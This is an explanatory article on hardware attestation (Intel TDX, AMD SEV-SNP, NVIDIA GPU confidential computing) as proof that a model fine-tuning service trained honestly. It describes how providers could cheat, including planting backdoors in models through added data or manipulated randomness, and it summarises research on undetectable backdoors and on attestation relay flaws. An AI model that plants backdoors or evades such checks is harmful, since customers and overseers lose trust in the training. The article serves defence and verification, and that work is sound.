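# Hardware attestation as proof that a fine-tuning service ran honestly

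## What a fine-tuning customer takes on trust, and what attestation offers

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained AI model, usually on a much smaller set of examples and for a narrower purpose. A customer without enough GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) can buy fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples and picks some settings, but cannot see what happens on the service's machines. Hardware attestation is a feature of recent server processors and GPUs that produces a signed statement of the software a machine has loaded, which others can check remotely. Chip makers developed it for cloud computing, where people run private work on computers they don't own. Researchers have since proposed it as evidence that a training run followed the agreed plan.

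In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts paired with correct responses (OpenAI, *Supervised fine-tuning*). According to Together AI's *Deploy a fine-tuned model*, the customer can then download the complete tuned weights (the numbers that make up the model), download only an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged base model), or leave the model with the company and send prompts to a hosted endpoint. Makers of proprietary models do not normally hand over weights, so their customers get only the endpoint. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI as its example of this arrangement, although OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning business. It closed fine-tuning to new organisations on May 7, 2026 and will take no new jobs from existing customers from January 6, 2027, according to its *Deprecations* page. Tuned models stay available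 until OpenAI retires their base models.

Downloaded weights let the customer test and inspect the product. They contain no readable record of how the service made it.

### One job, five claims

Suppose a customer orders one pass over 2,048 examples, in batches of 16, on a model with 8 billion parameters. This takes 128 training steps. Jin and colleagues measured 62.8 seconds for this much training on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with no safeguards running. Many real jobs are longer (three passes would take 384 steps), but the same logic applies.

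At each step the training software runs 16 examples through the model, scores the answers, computes a gradient (the direction in which each weight should move to improve the score) and adjusts the weights:

$$(\theta_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = \mathrm{Update}(\theta_t, s_t, g_t, \eta), \qquad t = 0, 1, \dots, 127$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $s_t$ for what the optimizer retains from earlier gradients, $g_t$ for the gradient from the current batch, and $\eta$ for settings such as the learning rate. The base model is $\theta_0$ and the product is $\theta_{128}$. The promise that the service "ran honestly" then comes apart into five claims, each of which can be false while the others are true:

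1. The base-model claim: $\theta_0$ is the model the customer chose.
2. The code-and-settings claim: the update rule, learning rate, batch size, numerical precision and random seed are the agreed ones.
3. The data claim: the 128 batches contain the customer's 2,048 examples, each of them once, and nothing else.
4. The steps claim: all 128 updates took place, and each began from exactly the weights that the previous one left.
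5. The delivery claim: $\theta_{128}$ is what the customer downloads, or what answers at the endpoint.

Cryptographers who want to prove a run correct have to fix much the same things in advance. The protocol in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has three public inputs: a hash of the starting weights, a description of the training program detailed enough to include the policy on random seeds, and a commitment to the dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A commitment is a published hash that fixes data without revealing them, so the customer can detect any later change. Jin and colleagues argue that checking the training is not enough, since a provider can tune a model faithfully and then serve a different one.

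None of the five claims concerns quality. An honest service will train on the customer's examples even if they contain something harmful. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning providers, excludes this case from its threat model because the provider still trained on the agreed data.

### How a service could cheat

The worry is older than large language models. *BadNets* (2017) described a customer who outsources training and gets back a model with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. More recent work adds forms of cheating that save the provider money. The table lists the main forms of cheating and the claims each one makes false.

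| What the provider does | Who describes it | Claim it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a weaker or cheaper model | Jin and colleagues; Xia and colleagues | Base model |
| Switches to a cheaper model partway through | Jin and colleagues | Steps |
| Changes the learning rate or shrinks the batches | Jin and colleagues; Xia and colleagues | Code and settings |
| Manipulates the random numbers | Xia and colleagues | Code and settings |
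| Leaves out examples, or adds its own | Jin and colleagues; Xia and colleagues | Data |
| Skips updates or whole passes | Jin and colleagues; Xia and colleagues | Steps |
| Tampers with gradients during the run | Xia and colleagues | Steps |
| Edits the weights after the last step | Jin and colleagues | Delivery |
| Serves the base model, or returns stored answers | Jin and colleagues | Delivery |

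These are examples of what a provider could do, not of what any named service has done. The savings would be real. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a client pays for three passes over 100,000 samples but receives one pass over 50,000, which is a sixth of the work. They also describe a case where the culprit is an employee rather than the company. The employee adds backdoor examples to the training set and removes them after the run.

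A backdoor has no row of its own because it can be introduced in several ways: added examples, altered gradients, chosen random numbers, or an edit at the end. Xia and colleagues also list forged records and rewritten training history, which don't themselves break any of the five claims but hide that something else did. Some cheats would leave records that look truthful. In the running example, a provider that secretly used batches of 8 would train on half the data, but it would still complete 128 steps and could show an ordinary-looking loss curve (the usual chart of error falling during training).

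### Why testing the finished model falls short

A customer can test a fine-tuned model for accuracy, and a badly under-trained one may well fail. The customer can also use a method called vTune, which involves planting harmless markers in the training data and looking for them in the fine-tuned model. Jin and colleagues object that vTune catches only a provider that skipped fine-tuning altogether.

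Backdoors are harder for a customer to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure accuracy on applications it held back, but it has no comparable way to rule out a backdoor that lets Snoogle get anyone approved by altering the last digits of the amount requested. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that such backdoors can exist in two forms. The first works for any classifier, and someone who can only query the model has no feasible way to find a single input on which the backdoored and clean versions differ. The second, built only for certain simple kinds of model, stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The trainer in this second form runs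 the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) strengthened the second result. For a class of deep networks, the honest and backdoored models follow almost the same statistical distribution, so any test can distinguish them only slightly better than by guessing, however much computing power it uses. The two training procedures differ only in how they generate the randomness of the first layer.

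These results do not carry over directly to the 8-billion-parameter job. The constructions that survive full inspection need particular architectures, such as one with a frozen random first layer, and a language model tuned from fixed weights is built differently. The point about randomness still applies, because fine-tuning also uses random numbers to shuffle the data and set an adapter's initial values. That is why the seed belongs among the agreed settings. As one remedy, Goldwasser and colleagues mention having the verifier supply the random numbers itself.

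For language models, the evidence is empirical and less clear-cut. *PoTS* (2025), which proposes checking training step by step, is based partly on the finding that checks made after training are poor at detecting small changes to the weights, which are enough to create a backdoor.

If the customer cannot tell from the finished model whether the service ran honestly, they need evidence about the process that produced it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that verifying the process works when the provider supplies only computing power and both sides have fixed the algorithm. It is much harder when the customer is also paying for expertise and leaves the choices to the provider, because then there is little "agreed" code to check against. This caveat applies to everything below.

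### What attestation adds

The weights in the running example take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. A standard hash of them is 32 bytes long, and changing a single weight changes the hash. Attestation also uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a statement, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

With these two tools alone, a service could give the customer a training manifest, which is a signed list of hashes for the code, settings, base model, dataset and output weights. But the signature would prove only that the service issued the manifest, and a dishonest service could sign a false one.

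Attestation moves the signing into hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose memory and running code the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. A TEE that holds a whole virtual machine is usually called a confidential virtual machine. As software loads, the hardware takes a measurement of it, which is a hash of the code or configuration. The hardware can then issue an attestation report, which lists those measurements and is signed with an attestation key held inside the chip. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, adds that the report identifies the processor and its firmware version, and that the processor's vendor certifies the key. The verifier, who is whoever checks the report, compares each measurement with a reference value, the hash expected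 if the machine loaded the agreed software.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, separates the roles a little further in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An attester produces evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party decides whether to trust the attester. A fine-tuning customer is always the relying party. It may verify the evidence itself or leave that to a firm it trusts.

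A matching measurement directly supports only one of the five claims, the one about code and settings, and it supports the settings part only if the measurement covers them. The other four claims depend on what the measured code does. If the code hashes the base model and the dataset as it reads them, carries out every training step, and puts a hash of the final weights into the signed report, a customer who trusts the code can also trust the rest of the run. If the code does none of this, a run that used the wrong data and the wrong model could still produce a valid report.

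### Confidentiality and integrity

The industry calls this confidential computing, a name that emphasizes secrecy. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE by three properties: outsiders cannot read the data in use, change the data, or change the code. The first property is confidentiality and the other two are integrity. A fine-tuning customer may want both, but whether the run was honest is almost entirely a question of integrity. Copying the 2,048 examples would leak them but leave all five claims true, whereas swapping one batch would make the data claim false even if nobody had read anything.

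Either property can exist without the other. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, keeps the data secret, but the Confidential Computing Consortium points out that it cannot by itself ensure that the right operations took place. Xia and colleagues propose an audit that tests whether the provider computed correctly, but the provider holds all the data unencrypted.

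Much of the published guidance emphasizes secrecy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), for instance, is about hiding prompts and weights during inference, and leaves fine-tuning out of scope. Secrecy still matters to the fine-tuning customer, because integrity depends on the attestation key staying secret. Anyone who extracts that key can sign reports about runs that never took place inside a TEE.

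### The service operator and the machine owner

"The provider" can be two companies. The service operator sells the fine-tuning and controls the software on the server. The machine owner has physical control of the server. A small operator may rent servers from a large cloud company, while a large operator may own its data centres and fill both roles.

Confidential computing usually serves someone who wrote the software inside the TEE and distrusts the host around it. A fine-tuning customer instead wants to check the operator, who probably wrote that software. Shielding the software from the host does not protect the customer from the software itself. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) states that the technology addresses threats from outside the workload. The customer's protection from the operator is the measurement, a hash that no longer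 matches the reference value if the operator loads an altered training program. This protection fails if the operator can get in and change things after launch, because measurements mainly cover the state at launch. The consortium warns about remote logins for this reason, and its strictest level of adoption disables them.

Attestation offers weaker protection against the machine's owner. ANSSI distinguishes a malicious administrator, who attacks through software, from a physical attacker, who can read and write the memory chips and tamper with the wiring between components. It notes that hardware vendors explicitly do not promise to resist physical attacks. The Confidential Computing Consortium set a wider scope in 2022, when it said that TEEs should address monitoring of the memory bus and excluded only long or invasive physical attacks. By 2026 it said that the technology does not stop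 all physical attacks and depends partly on the physical security of the data centre. That security does not protect customers from the company that provides it.

So it matters who owns the server. An operator that owns its servers could mount a physical attack alone, but one that rents from an independent cloud company would need help from that company or from a dishonest technician there.

ANSSI is more pessimistic. It considers the technology too weak even against a hostile administrator who makes a targeted software attack. It also holds that users can never meaningfully attest a "confidential service" run by a provider, because the service is shared and stays under the provider's control. A fine-tuning service might answer part of that objection by running each job in its own confidential virtual machine, publishing the code, and letting the customer check the attestation report directly.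 An operator that also owns the machine could still carry out the physical attack.

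## How a processor attests to the software in a confidential virtual machine

Suppose the service runs the 128-step job in a confidential virtual machine of its own. The server's ordinary system software, called the host, loads that virtual machine. The host includes the hypervisor, which divides the hardware among virtual machines. The customer has no reason to trust the host. In the two main server designs, Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP (the current form of its Secure Encrypted Virtualization), a protected part of the processor hashes what the host loads.

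### From loading to signature

On an Intel server, the TDX module does the hashing. It is Intel-signed software that runs in a processor mode closed to the host. The host adds the virtual machine's first pages of memory, and the module folds them into a running hash called MRTD. Intel specifies that MRTD uses SHA-384, a standard hash function with a 48-byte output. According to *Attestation Report*, a guide from the vendor enclaive, the host then sends a command that finalises the value, and nothing can extend it afterwards. The guide gives the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the operating system, as an example of what MRTD covers. The operating system and the training software load later, and their hashes go into other registers.

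AMD gives the work to a small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor. The host sends it commands to start, update and finish the launch. QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* explains that the processor's firmware responds by creating a new memory-encryption key for the virtual machine and encrypting the boot images. The firmware also computes a launch digest, AMD's counterpart to MRTD. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes what this digest covers in Contrast, a product for running containers (packaged applications) in confidential virtual machines: the operating system's kernel, initial file system and kernel command line. The host can also supply the expected digest in an "ID block", and the processor aborts the boot if the computed digest differs. The customer still needs the report, because a dishonest host could supply an ID block that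 matches altered software.

Once the virtual machine is running, software inside it can request an attestation report and include up to 64 bytes of its choice. The hardware side adds the measurements, firmware versions and settings. On AMD, the Secure Processor signs the result. On Intel, the TDX module prepares the result and a separate protected program, the Quoting Enclave, signs it. An AMD report is 1,184 bytes long, according to source code in the archive of Debian, a Linux distribution.

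| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | MRTD, 48 bytes | MEASUREMENT, 48 bytes |
| Runtime registers | Four, of 48 bytes each | None |
| Field fixed at launch for the workload's configuration | MROWNERCONFIG, 48 bytes | HOST_DATA, 32 bytes |
| Free field | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |
| Signer | Quoting Enclave | AMD Secure Processor |

### Runtime registers

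The four Intel registers, which Linux kernel documentation (2025) lists as RTMR 0 to 3, start at zero when the virtual machine starts. Software inside the virtual machine cannot set them to a value it likes. It can only extend them:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{event}))$$

$H$ is SHA-384, $\|$ joins two strings of bytes, and the event is whatever file or setting the software wants to record. Suppose the firmware records a boot image $B$, which holds the operating system and training libraries, and the boot image then records a training script $S$. If both go into the same register, it takes these values:

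$$R_0 = 0, \qquad R_1 = H(R_0 \,\|\, H(B)), \qquad R_2 = H(R_1 \,\|\, H(S))$$

Each update turns 96 bytes into 48. If the operator swaps in a script that secretly uses batches of 8, the last step gives a different value from $R_2$, and nobody knows a practical way to choose further events that would return the register to $R_2$. Recording $S$ before $B$ also gives a different value. If an extra tool is loaded after the script and something records it, that record changes the register again, to $R_3$.

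The verifier cannot work backwards from $R_2$ to the events, so the service sends the report with an event log that lists $H(B)$ and $H(S)$ in order. The verifier starts from zero, applies the rule to each entry and checks whether the result equals the signed value. The log needs no protection of its own, since any missing or altered entry would produce the wrong result.

The hardware doesn't check that a recorded hash belongs to the file that runs next. A malicious boot image could record the agreed script's hash and run a different script. The verifier would detect this because the firmware would already have recorded the boot image's own hash, which would match no reference value. Each stage has to measure the next one before starting it, and the evidence is reliable only up to the first stage that doesn't do so.

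AMD's report has no extendable registers. One workaround is to put more into the launch measurement. Secret Network, which sells confidential virtual machines, includes the firmware, kernel, command line, both file systems and the configuration file that determines which containers run. Changing a line in that file therefore changes the machine's measurement. Another workaround is to run a virtual TPM (a software version of the security chip found in many computers) in a privileged part of the virtual machine. The virtual TPM has extendable registers, but the launch measurement must cover the TPM too.

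### What the launch measurement leaves out

A launch measurement can't include software outside the kernel and file system present at launch, as the vendor Confidential AI points out in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*.

A fine-tuning operator with many customers would find it convenient to build one general-purpose image that downloads the training script after boot, installs the newest version of each package and reads the learning rate from a settings file. Every job would then have the same launch measurement, whatever the image downloaded. A valid report would give the customer evidence about the downloader but almost none about the training.

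The operator can close this gap by building the script, packages and settings into the image, or by having the measured image hash each download into a runtime register before using it. The image could also contain a list of permitted hashes and refuse anything else. Contrast uses a form of this on AMD. According to Edgeless Systems, the hash of a policy goes into the HOST_DATA field, which appears in the signed report. This works only if the policy is correct. In August 2026 Edgeless Systems published a critical advisory because the policies its software generated did not detect every substituted image.

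AMD's launch measurement omits the contents of the page that tells the virtual machine which features the processor has. The Secure Processor instead checks that page against a policy. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, warns that this check helps only if the kernel relies on the checked page throughout the boot.

### The verifier's checks

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, reduces verification to three checks: a valid signature under the manufacturer's certificates, a measurement that matches a trusted list, and a fresh nonce. A careful verifier in the fine-tuning case would make six:

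1. Certificate chain. A certificate vouches for the key that signed the report, a second certificate vouches for the first, and so on up to a root certificate that Intel or AMD publishes. An unbroken chain shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine processor.
2. Revocation. The manufacturer publishes lists of certificates that it no longer stands behind. A verifier with an out-of-date list may still accept a stolen attestation key.
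3. Firmware version. Old firmware may have known flaws, including some that let an attacker forge measurements. Intel describes attestation as a way to confirm that all the components behind TDX are up to date or at an expected level. AMD derives the signing key partly from the firmware version, so different versions sign with different keys.
4. Nonce. The verifier sends a random number, and the signed report must contain it. Otherwise the service could resend a report from last month.
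5. Debug flag. Intel's design has a debug mode in which the host can modify a virtual machine's state and memory. A virtual machine in that mode can have a perfect launch measurement and no protection, so the verifier must reject it. On AMD the equivalent permission is part of the guest policy.
6. Reference value. The launch measurement and any runtime registers must all match.

Leaving out one check can make the others useless. According to an August 2026 advisory, the verifier in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI workloads, could accept AMD evidence whose free field was empty or missing. That field should contain the nonce and the virtual machine's key. The advisory rated the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10, although the flaw was in the verifier and exploiting it required no weakness in the processor.

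### Where the reference value comes from

The sixth check is the hardest for a customer to make alone, because a measurement is 48 bytes with no readable content. If the customer gets the reference value from the operator, a match shows that the operator loaded the software it said it would load. This helps against intruders and against a machine owner who tampers with the software before launch, but not against an operator that wrote a dishonest training program and published its hash.

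To rule that out, somebody has to connect the hash to source code that people can read. The usual method is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same bytes. Ordinary builds often fail this test because they insert the time of compilation, list files in a varying order or fetch the newest version of a package. Since one changed byte changes the hash, the publisher must eliminate all of these differences. The customer can then rebuild the image, calculate its measurement and compare the result with the report. A customer without the skill or time can rely on an auditor who has done this, but must then trust the auditor too.

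Published source code doesn't help much without a reproducible build, because the customer cannot tell whether the running image came from that source. Even with a reproducible build, somebody still has to read the source, because a program that skips every third batch would also match perfectly when rebuilt. The customer also needs reference values for the virtual firmware, which may come from a cloud company rather than the operator, and needs new values after every security update. In an essay on the blog Unmitigated Risk, a supporter of confidential computing says that the infrastructure for attestation "does not work at scale". The work looks manageable for a single fine-tuning image that changes a few times a year, but it would be much harder for a large service that updates its software daily.

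### Tying a key to the virtual machine

Even after a report passes all six checks, the customer needs a way to send data only to the virtual machine it describes. The report's free field provides one. After launch, the virtual machine generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its protected memory. When the customer sends a nonce, the virtual machine requests a report whose 64-byte free field contains the nonce and a hash of the public key, each 32 bytes long. The report's signature covers both the software measurement and the key hash, so the customer can encrypt data with the public key and expect that only the measured software can decrypt it. Secret Network's product uses the field for a certificate's fingerprint and a nonce from the GPU's separate report.

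The processor signs the free field without interpreting it. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out that valid evidence therefore doesn't show how the software generated the key, or that nobody else has a copy. They cite a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. Keys made from such numbers might be guessable, though the researchers do not claim that this happened in any attested service.

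Attestation can also control access to secrets. Confidential AI describes a company that licenses a costly model to a customer but doesn't want the customer to copy it. The company encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key broker, a program that releases keys according to a policy. The customer's server sends the broker an attestation report, and the broker releases the key only if the report shows the approved software. The server then decrypts the weights inside the confidential virtual machine.

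A fine-tuning customer can encrypt the 2,048 examples, upload them and tell the broker to release the key only to the agreed training image. An operator that loads a different image cannot decrypt the examples. This is stronger than checking a report after the run, because the wrong software never gets readable data. It does not settle the claims about training steps and delivery.

The policy also has to identify the right program. Confidential AI found that two groups of containers on the same server had identical attestations, because the launch measurement covered the whole virtual machine and not the containers that started later. If the broker relied on that measurement alone, one group could fetch the other's secrets. A service that trains several customers' models inside one virtual machine would have the same problem. Giving each job its own virtual machine avoids this problem, as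 long as each policy specifies a measurement or key specific to that job.

### When the report and the connection belong to different machines

Customers normally upload data over TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, which identifies the software at the other end. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that running a service in a confidential virtual machine does not determine where the customer's TLS connection ends. The customer therefore needs a valid certificate and a valid report from the same endpoint.

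In 2026 Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and several co-authors showed that existing designs fail at this point. SC Media's news brief *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) combined two of their papers. The first, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), is about diversion, where a connection meant for one server ends at another. It traces the problem to protocols that send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. A client using such a protocol learns what software the server runs but doesn't get the usual proof of whose server it is.

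The second paper contains the result on relay, where a client accepts a genuine report from one machine while its encrypted connection ends at an attacker's. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, used ProVerif, a tool that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks. They tested whether a design satisfies this condition:

$$\forall\, e, x, y: \quad \mathrm{Client}(e, x) \wedge \mathrm{Server}(e, y) \Rightarrow x = y$$

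Here $e$ is the evidence, $x$ is the client's secret and $y$ is the attested server's. The condition requires the client and server to hold the same secret whenever they handle the same evidence. A relay violates it because the client shares its secret with the attacker. The paper applies the condition in turn to the first shared secret of the handshake, the key that encrypts the client's later handshake messages, and the key that encrypts the client's actual data, which is the only one of the three that directly protects an upload.

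An analysis of seven values that a design could put in the free field of a report sent during the handshake found all of them insecure.

| Value in the free field | Where the authors found it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's system, as of July 2026 |
| Client's attestation nonce | No product listed |
| Early exporter (a value computed from the client's opening message) | No product listed |
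| Server's public key | No product listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An earlier IETF draft |

None of these values includes a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. A machine can pass a nonce on to another machine, and a public key identifies the right machine only while the matching private key stays secret.

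The resulting entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both Intel and AMD processors. An attacker must first extract the server's short-lived TLS private key, through physical access or through attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour, and can then impersonate the attested service and receive data the client meant for it. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026.

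SC Media also linked the CVE to Contrast and to Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. That link comes from the researchers' analysis, not the CVE entry. Edgeless Systems published an advisory on relay attacks against Contrast in July. Privasys, another vendor, published several advisories in September and moved its software to a different design. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable, and they listed no advisory from Meta.

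How much this matters depends on how hard it is to get the private key. Steve Van Lare, an executive at the confidential computing vendor Anjuna, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) that the flaw lies in one way of binding evidence to a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. Anjuna sells an alternative, but the CVE entry supports the distinction. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines, treats designs that bind the server's certificate as robust because it assumes that only a physical attack could leak the key. Sardar and colleagues reject that assumption, citing software faults and poor random numbers. They also mention keys supplied to the virtual machine at runtime, which should worry a fine-tuning customer most, because an operator that creates the TLS key and supplies it to the virtual machine already has a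 copy.

The IETF is still working on a standard. The charter of its working group, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for evidence bound to the TLS connection and for formal analysis alongside the drafting. The draft of the older handshake design was withdrawn on July 23, 2026. A successor, Sheffer's *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026), was still an individual proposal in August, and Sardar and colleagues say that it remains open to relay attacks because it binds no shared secret. They want the two ends to finish an ordinary handshake first and exchange evidence afterwards, a design that Usama and Tiru (2026) presented to the group. Sardar is one of the two presenters, so he has a stake in the outcome. In the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT* group, Paul Wouters objected that it is unclear how to stop an application from using the connection before the attestation check has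 finished. An upload tool that started too early could send part of the dataset to an unverified machine.

In the running example, all of the customer's checks would still pass during a relay attack. The certificate chain, nonce and reference value would be correct, but for a different machine from the one receiving the 2,048 examples. The attacker could read the examples and pass altered ones to the genuine virtual machine. The attacker would also get any decryption key the customer sent over the same connection, so safe key release depends on a secure channel.

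The data would no longer be secret, but the customer could still detect altered examples by comparing a hash made before the upload with the hash the training code reports for the data it received. This assumes the attacker had not also stolen an attestation key. The same comparison can detect changes to the weights on their way back to the customer.

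## How the GPU joins the attested boundary, and what training there costs

A CPU report covers the software in a confidential virtual machine, but a GPU does most of the arithmetic in a training run. In the 128-step job, the virtual machine prepares the batches and the GPU carries out the updates. The CPU report doesn't describe the GPU, which is a separate device with its own memory and firmware, connected to the processor by PCIe (the standard link for expansion cards).

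The host also decides which device the virtual machine gets. It could attach a GPU with altered firmware, or a device that imitates a GPU and returns gradients chosen by the operator. The steps claim would then be false, but all six of the verifier's checks would still pass because the virtual machine would contain the agreed training script.

Disks and network cards only carry data, so the virtual machine can protect it by encrypting everything before handing it over. Encryption alone isn't enough for a GPU, which needs the examples and weights in readable form to compute on them, so the customer has to trust the GPU itself.

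NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing mode extends a confidential virtual machine's protection to the GPU. The mode first appeared in the H100, a Hopper-generation chip, and continues in the newer Blackwell generation. It requires a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

### From power-on to a signed report

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) is NVIDIA's own outline of the scheme. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at IBM Research and Ohio State University, fills in much of the detail from a study of a working H100. It appeared at MLSys 2026, a machine learning systems conference.

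When the GPU resets with the mode switched on, several small processors inside it start in turn, and each runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. One of the first, the Foundation Security Processor, checks the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources. That firmware comes from the driver (NVIDIA's software inside the virtual machine) and passes through memory that the host can change. The signature check prevents the host from substituting its own version.

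The driver and the GPU System Processor next agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if others can read the messages. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from the secret for different kinds of traffic.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory, so transfers go through a bounce buffer, an area of unprotected memory that both can reach. The sender encrypts the data before putting it there and attaches an authentication tag, a short code that the receiver can recompute. If the host alters a batch in the buffer, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. Replaying an old batch also fails, because each side keeps its own count of messages.

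A firewall blocks the host's usual access to the protected part of GPU memory and to most control registers, the small storage locations that configure the device. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the H100's whole 16-megabyte register space, four bytes at a time. With the mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 locations (0.02%) still returned a value. NVIDIA publishes no documentation for these registers, and the researchers want the company to explain what the exposed ones do and why they must stay open.

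The virtual machine must still verify that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA device. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture. The GPU derives an attestation key from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware, and the identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. Software in the virtual machine collects the chain of five certificates from the attestation key's certificate to NVIDIA's root certificate. The driver supplies three of them, including the root, which the software replaces with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. The software then uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

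If the chain is valid, the software requests the GPU's attestation report. The report has 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It also lists the driver and firmware versions. NVIDIA publishes reference values for each version in signed files. The software downloads the matching files, checks their signatures and compares every record with the permitted values. The GPU fails if any record doesn't match.

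This is easier for a customer than checking a CPU report, because the manufacturer supplies the reference values without the operator's involvement. But most of the GPU's protected firmware is closed, so the customer can't rebuild it from source, as a careful customer might with the training image, and has to trust NVIDIA's signature.

### Joining the two reports

The GPU report identifies the hardware, its firmware and the driver, but contains no measurement of the training program. The virtual machine sends the GPU its kernels (the small programs that a GPU runs) after attestation, much as it sends data. The GPU report would therefore be the same whether the service ran the agreed script, a script that secretly used batches of 8, or a program that did no training at all.

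Evidence about the program has to come from the CPU side. The simplest way to connect the two is to let the measured software check the GPU:

1. The CPU report shows that the machine loaded an image with the agreed training program, NVIDIA's driver and a program for checking GPUs.
2. The checking program asks the GPU for a fresh report and compares it with NVIDIA's reference values.
3. The training program starts only if the GPU passes, and sends its work over the encrypted session that the measured driver set up.

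A customer who trusts the image then needs only the CPU report, since software with that measurement would not have trained on a GPU that failed the check. The third step is the weak point. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, programs written with CUDA, NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs, can run only after attestation succeeds. Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) describe a looser rule, under which the driver accepts no work until either NVIDIA's attestation software or the user sets a "GPU-ready" flag. An operator could build an image that sets the flag without checking anything, and the GPU would train normally.

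The same notes give a second reason not to rely on the flag. The GPUs have a developer mode, which gives programmers access to performance counters that could reveal what the GPU is doing. In that mode the flag is on from the start, but the GPU fails attestation, so software has to check the attestation report, not just the flag, to catch it.

The customer can also ask to see both reports, or have a service check them. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a blog post from July 2026, describes a remote service that verifies the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements. A fine-tuning customer could have the key to the encrypted examples released only if this combined check passes.

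But two valid reports don't necessarily describe the same server. An operator could pair a CPU report from one machine with a GPU report from another, as in the relay problem, where an attacker passes on genuine evidence from the wrong place. NVIDIA's post doesn't explain what ties the two reports together. Secret Network's product, described earlier, puts the nonce from the GPU's report into the free field of the CPU's report. This shows that the software in the virtual machine linked the CPU report to that particular GPU report, but not that the GPU report came from the GPU the software went on to use. For that, the customer again depends on the measured code.

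Either way, the customer's trust in the GPU's work depends on the CPU report, and the GPU's identity key can't make up for a forged CPU report. Researchers have used stolen CPU attestation keys to bypass GPU attestation as well.

### What outside researchers could and could not check

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver but keeps CUDA and most of the GPU's firmware closed. Its descriptions of the scheme are also inconsistent in places. An NVIDIA talk attributed attestation to the Foundation Security Processor, while its patents attribute it to SEC2, another small processor in the GPU. Gu and colleagues consider this discrepancy harmless because both processors are inside the trusted boundary, but it shows how little information outsiders have.

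They therefore added logging to the open parts of the driver, read the bounce buffers from the host's side, and triggered memory errors to see how the GPU reported them. They also replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library CUDA uses, with a modified version to see when CUDA encrypted data and with which key. In this way, they identified six paths by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU.

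| Path | What is protected | What is exposed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Contents of commands and replies | Queue metadata, which the host can read and change |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Contents | Timing, which can hint at the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | Contents | A pointer that moves when an error occurs |
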